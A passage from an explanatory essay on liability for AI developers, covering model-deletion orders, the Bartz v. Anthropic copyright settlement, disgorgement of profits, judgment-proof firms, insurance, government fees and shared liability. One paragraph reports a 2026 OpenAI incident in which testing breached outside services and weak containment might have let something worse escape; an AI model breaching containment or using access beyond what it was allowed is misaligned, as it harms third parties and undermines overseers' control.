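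A broader order could reach newer models. The Everalbum settlement covered any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data, and similar wording might cover a new model trained on an old one's answers. But such an order could also destroy a model worth billions because of a tiny share of its training data. *Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024) argues that deletion would be disproportionate in cases such as the *New York Times*' suit against OpenAI over the use of the newspaper's articles for training.

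Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts consider how much of a model's value comes from the illegal data, how blameworthy the developer was, and whether a milder remedy would work, such as filtering the model's answers or removing the data's influence on the model. In a review for Jotwell, law professor Margot Kaminski objects that measuring the data's share of the value would undo one of deletion's main advantages, which is that nobody has to put a price on the wrong.

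After an accident, the complaint would usually be about what the model did, not where its data came from. Lee compares deletion in such cases to a product recall. Regulators can begin a recall with warnings or repairs and stop sales only if those fail. She also points out that deletion can hurt innocent businesses that have built products on the model. If the developer had let people download the model, deleting its own copy would not stop criminals from using theirs.

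### Bartz v. Anthropic

The closest test of these remedies against a frontier developer is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case rather than a negligence claim. Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup ruled that AI companies may train on legally bought books but not on illegal copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion.

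A second judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. It covers 482,460 books at about $3,000 each, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Copyright law lets owners claim damages within a fixed range without proving harm or gain, so the settlement is not disgorgement. The usual minimum is $750 a book and the maximum for deliberate copying is $150,000, so Anthropic could in theory have owed $72 billion.

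Low odds of liability were much less of a problem here than in most injury cases, because the parties had a list of the books Anthropic had downloaded. Owners claimed payment for 91.3% of those books. Victims of AI-assisted fraud will rarely have such a list.

The settlement was also large compared with what Anthropic saved. If each book had cost $20 to buy and scan, the whole list would have cost less than $10 million. A developer that saw even a 1% chance of a similar settlement would save money by buying the books.

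However, a fixed sum soon becomes easier for a fast-growing company to pay. When Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, its revenue was running at just over $5 billion a year by its own account, so the settlement was more than three months' revenue. By October 2026 it took in that much in a week. It is paying in instalments until September 2027, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

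Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and all copies, but it keeps its models. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that no part of the two pirate libraries was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. If so, even an order like Everalbum's might not have covered those models. The authors who settled gave up only their claims over Anthropic's past copying, and can still sue over what its models write or anything it did from 25 August 2025 onwards. About 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own suits.

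Some evidence suggests that the threat of liability changed how Anthropic obtained books. According to Judge Alsup's 2025 ruling, the company became less keen on pirated books for legal reasons and began buying and scanning printed ones in 2024. It seems to have changed course before the authors sued, though it kept the pirated files. The settlement's effect on other developers is harder to identify. OpenAI was already paying news publishers for their articles in 2023, so later deals like this may have other causes.

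### Which profits came from the unsafe release?

A court could divide the profits from the Kentucky cave by measuring how much of the cave lay under the neighbour's land. Dividing the profits would be harder if a developer sold one subscription to ten models and had released only one of them without proper tests, because customers may have subscribed for the other nine.

The SEC accepted in *Sripetch* that it can take only profits the wrongdoing caused. A court applying this rule would compare the developer's earnings with what it would have earned if it had run the tests. The table applies several measures to the earlier race, in which testing costs the firm $40 million plus $60 million in lost sales. The other assumptions are that the model earns $900 million in total and that launching early makes a $1 trillion developer 0.5% more valuable.

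| What the court counts | Gain | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the skipped tests | $40 million | Leaves out the extra sales |
| Skipped tests and extra sales | $100 million | The court must estimate how many customers a delay would have cost |
| All profit from the model | $900 million | Includes profit that a tested model would also have earned |
| Rise in the company's value | $5 billion | The company has not received the money, and the price may have risen for other reasons |

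The second measure fits the rule best, but it leaves out growth in the company's value, which may be the most important gain in a race between developers. A developer might launch early at a loss to win customers who will be profitable years later. A court limited to net profits would find nothing to take, even though the early launch had made the company far more valuable.

Even a perfect estimate would not be enough unless the developer was certain to pay. If it had a 90% chance of having to give up the $100 million, it would still expect to gain $10 million by skipping the tests. If the developer had advertised the model as fully tested, a state might be able to sue as soon as it learned the claim was false, without waiting for an accident, and seek the profits from customers who had relied on the claim.

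## Harms larger than the developer can pay for

Compensation, punitive damages and surrendered profits all have to come out of what the developer owns. Alphabet could probably pay for a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage. No company could pay for one as costly as the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses both figures to show how large an AI catastrophe might be.

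Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could take a $2 billion precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. The precaution would reduce the expected harm to society by $5 billion, more than twice its cost. But the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its expected damages would fall by at most $0.5 billion, and it would decline. Anthropic, at nearly $2.2 trillion, would save at most $1.1 billion, and Alphabet, at about $3.6 trillion, at most $1.8 billion. The precaution would pay for itself only at a firm worth more than $4 trillion.

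Even these figures are probably too high. Much of a developer's market value would vanish before any victim could collect it. A government might also rescue a developer that the economy depended on. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair.

### Shavell's judgment-proof firm

Shavell analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a firm's assets, W, are smaller than the harm, they replace the damages in the earlier formula, and the firm chooses the level of care that minimises

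c(x) + p(x) · W

The firm takes only as much care as a harm of size W would justify, however much larger the real harm might be. It also does too many dangerous things, because it ignores most of the harm when deciding whether an activity is worthwhile.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a firm that takes reasonable care avoids all of its expected damages. The $4 trillion threshold assumes strict liability. Under negligence, the threshold falls to $2 trillion, and both Anthropic and Alphabet would take the precaution. This assumes they would certainly be held liable for skipping it, even if the disaster would have happened anyway.

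Studies of pollution support Shavell's prediction. Akey and Appel found that plants polluted more after their parent companies gained protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs, mostly where the subsidiary probably couldn't pay. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post bonds to cover clean-up costs they might fail to pay. Many of the smallest producers left the industry, larger ones carried on much as before, and environmental damage fell.

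These were mostly firms that an ordinary clean-up could bankrupt. Researchers have no comparable evidence on trillion-dollar companies, so the prediction for those companies rests on theory.

### How much incentive is left

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan, has made the same point about AI. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes his example of a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage with the help of an Anthropic model, when Anthropic was worth $800 billion. Ball concludes that a company has "little incentive" to prevent such a catastrophe if prevention is costly now. He argued in an earlier essay, Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, that managers tend to put such extreme risks aside. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

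Baker replies that the incentive is too small but still considerable. Suppose the attack has a one in 10,000 chance of happening, and claims of $400 billion would bankrupt the company. The expected loss is $500 million for society but only $40 million for the company, or 8% as much. In Baker's model, the company would still spend $13.3 million on safety, which is 38% of the $35.2 million that would be best for society, because the first safety measures a company takes usually achieve the most. Spending the other $22 million would prevent about $100 million more in expected harm.

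This reply works for safety measures that a company can buy a little at a time, but not for the $2 billion precaution, which the developer has to take in full or not at all.

### Small accidents with the same cause

A precaution against a catastrophe may also prevent smaller accidents whose damages the developer can pay in full. If the $2 billion precaution also cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 4% to 2%, it would save the $1 trillion developer another $2 billion in expected damages. The total expected saving would be $2.5 billion, so the developer would take the precaution.

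OpenAI's hacking incident in July 2026 suggests that small and large accidents can share a cause. Porcaro, a law professor at Duke, counted at least four breaches of outside services in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). The known data loss was fairly harmless, but the same weak containment might have let something much more destructive escape. Porcaro wants courts to apply strict liability to the kind of testing that led to these breaches. But he notes that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for activities that risk physical injury or property damage, and these breaches mainly exposed data.

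The argument has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that the developer expects to pay for the smaller accidents. If the developer paid for only one accident in three, the precaution would save it about $0.8 billion, and it would again decline to take the precaution. Second, the argument assumes that the precaution works against both kinds of accident. Better containment might, but a safeguard that only stops people from building biological weapons would prevent few minor injuries.

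### What compulsory insurance could add

Several proposals try to make the developer take into account the harm it can't pay for. The table shows who would save money if the $1 trillion developer took the $2 billion precaution, assuming strict liability and accurate prices.

| Rule | Developer saves | Others save |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| Compulsory insurance of $10 billion, at a fixed premium | $0.5 billion | Insurer: $5 million |
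| Cover for the whole $10 trillion, priced by risk | $5 billion | Nothing |
| Other developers, together worth $7 trillion, cover the excess | $0.5 billion | Other developers: $3.5 billion |

A developer would not buy full cover voluntarily, because an insurer would have to charge at least $10 billion to cover the whole disaster, while an uninsured developer expects to lose at most $1 billion. A legislature could make cover compulsory, but no insurer could pay out $10 trillion. Weil says the largest liability policy available is about $10 billion, which would give the insurer very little reason to care about the catastrophe. Such a policy would mainly reduce smaller accidents, and would reduce catastrophes only if they had the same causes as those accidents.

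To set a premium that rewards care, an insurer needs to know several things:

- how likely an accident is, and how much it would cost
- how many policyholders a single failure would affect
- how much each precaution reduces the risk
- whether the developer still takes those precautions after it has bought the policy

Whether the insurer can observe the developer's precautions matters most for deterrence. If it cannot, the premium is the same with or without them, and the insurer pays for accidents that the developer would otherwise have paid for. The developer then has less reason to be careful, a problem called moral hazard. Shavell showed that compulsory insurance can therefore make firms less careful than they would be with no insurance.

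Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts prevent more accidents than moral hazard causes. An insurer can make the developer bear part of each loss, inspect its safety work, charge lower premiums for safer practices, or refuse to cover a dangerous model. It can also pay for safety research that every developer could use.

Insurers have used premiums to encourage safer underground fuel tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied Michigan's decision to close a public fund that had covered leaks. Tank owners then had to rely on private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks, and leaks fell by about a fifth relative to states that kept their funds. AI risk is likely to be harder to price, because insurers had records of thousands of similar tanks, whereas there are only a few frontier developers and they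 change their models every few months.

Trout therefore favours requiring developers to insure only against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialist insurer would cover the few major developers, so competing insurers could not win business by charging too little. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that the developer owns and that covers only that developer, because no outsider would then judge the risk.

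### How insurers treat AI in 2026

Insurers are moving away from covering AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites April 2026 reporting that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. But insurers don't have to use the exclusions regulators approve, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

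This leaves policyholders uncertain about their cover. In September most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, so claims could end in dispute. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the market as split. By November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most policyholders had not checked theirs, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

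CSIS also reproduces an analysis of 14 AI risks under eight common types of corporate insurance policy. Of the 112 combinations, insurers covered 13 and offered limited cover for another nine. They still covered some risks, including bodily injury and property damage caused by defective AI. Some specialist insurers sell separate AI policies, but these pay at most $25 million to $50 million.

Frontier developers can buy more cover than that, but not nearly enough for a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, which would pay for 30 awards of $10 million. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic's insurance did not even cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

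Insurers normally rely on their customers' losses happening at different times. If thousands of hospitals, banks and employers use the same model, one defect could lead to claims from all of them at once. Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's of London insurance market, most answers about AI were based on opinion rather than data.

This retreat affects a rich developer less than it affects its customers. A start-up may be unable to win contracts without insurance, but Alphabet can pay ordinary claims itself, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. A developer that pays its own claims keeps its full incentive to prevent accidents whose damages it can afford. But no outside insurer has inspected its safety work or can refuse to cover a launch. A law that required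 insurance and didn't accept captives would give an outside insurer that power over even the richest developers.

### Minimum assets and a government fee

A legislature could instead require each developer to have enough assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell pointed out in a 2005 article that such a rule can exclude firms whose work is worth more than the harm it risks. Requiring assets of $4 trillion would make the $2 billion precaution worthwhile for every firm that qualified, but even Alphabet would not have qualified in late October. A lower minimum of $20 billion would keep out start-ups without changing how much Alphabet could lose.

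Developers could also raise money from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. Investors would presumably demand higher interest from less careful developers. But existing catastrophe bonds total only tens of billions of dollars, so they could not cover a loss of trillions.

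A government can promise to cover larger losses than any insurer can. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover developers for catastrophes and charge each one a compulsory fee based on its risk. In the example, a fee for the whole risk would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion if the developer took the precaution. The developer would save this money straight away, even if no disaster ever happened. The fee would therefore give developers a reason to reduce even the risk of human extinction, after which no government could compensate anyone.

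The fee is hard to set. Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own, and use a scoring method that rewards answers more common than the experts collectively predicted. This is meant to encourage honesty and effort, but honest experts can still be wrong. If they put the chance of disaster at one in 100,000 when it was really one in 1,000, the precaution would reduce the fee by only $50 million, and the developer would not take it.

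### Making rivals cover the excess

Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If a developer caused a catastrophe that it could not pay for, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. The proposal is based on the state funds that collect money from surviving insurers to pay claims when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, which officials might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

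The rule gives a careless developer's rivals a reason to intervene. The careless developer pays no more, since it already loses everything. In the example, the other developers would save $3.5 billion if the $1 trillion developer took the precaution, so they could offer it $1.6 billion towards the cost and all of them would gain. Friedman also expects developers to share safety tools, agree on common standards and pay for outside audits, perhaps with an exemption from antitrust law.

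Rivals may not manage this, because each would prefer the others to pay and has good reason to hide its plans and test results from them. Friedman's suggested measures of riskiness also mostly reflect size, so a developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same share unless the formula also counted care. And an AI catastrophe could make all the developers' share prices collapse together, leaving much less than $7 trillion for victims.

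Sharing the cost could also encourage carelessness if rivals started paying too early. Friedman's main answer is to make them pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. But this might bankrupt a developer whose staff were needed to prevent further harm, so Friedman also considers letting it survive and repay its rivals over time. The plan depends on courts holding developers liable.

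American nuclear power companies already share liability in a similar way. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator has to contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability at the money available. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that this cap does not limit the harm an accident can do.

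### Should tort law lead or fill gaps?

A regulator, like a judge enforcing an order, can penalise a developer before any disaster happens, which avoids the judgment-proof problem. If the regulator caught nine violations in ten, a penalty of slightly more than $2.2 billion would make the developer take the $2 billion precaution. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay that penalty. But the regulator would have to know that the precaution was worth requiring. If the precaution prevented only a tenth as much harm as expected, the rule would cost $1.5 billion more than it saved.

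Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should fill the gaps that regulation leaves. Another reason they distrust liability is that it relies on each developer's own view of the danger. The developers most eager to release a model may be those that have wrongly convinced themselves it is safe, and the threat of damages will not stop them. A regulator could impose the same precautions on everyone.

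Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that regulators know less about AI than developers do and have to estimate its dangers before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can learn from how a system failed. Regulators can require established precautions, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Strict liability would reward developers for finding precautions that no rule requires. Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for the same reason. Regulators knew how to make reactors safe, but AI developers still have to discover how to do this for their systems, and a cap on liability would weaken their reason to try.

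Weil agrees that compensation alone cannot deter the largest harms, so he relies on his formula for punitive damages and on compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not get insurance or raise enough capital could not deploy the model. This requirement would work much like a licence, and Weil concedes that it is partly regulation. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about whether officials or insurers should decide which launches are too dangerous. Many insurers in 2026 are excluding AI because they cannot estimate the risk, so they are poorly prepared for that role.

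Weil also accepts that liability would do little if a foreign government stole a model that the developer could not have protected. Liability would miss some indirect harm too. For example, if one company published a model that helped foreign competitors catch up, and this pushed a third company into a careless launch, no court would make the first company pay for the resulting accident.

For ordinary injuries, tort law may need less reform than many scholars assume. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), argue that courts can often judge whether a company acted reasonably, or whether a product's design was defective, without knowing how the AI reached its decision. They expect different uses of AI to need different rules, including negligence, product liability, strict liability and new statutes. They also think the availability of insurance should help determine how much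 liability is reasonable. But insurance would be a poor guide for the richest developers, which can pay for many accidents that no insurer will cover.

Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors, has since defended negligence, with some changes, as the main basis for suits against developers. If a model did something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as hacking into a bank, he would let the case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. But he now calls liability without regulation "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers that only they are well placed to find. He wants the government or neutral experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate. A regulator with that power could order the kind of study the firm in the earlier example would refuse even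 if it were free.
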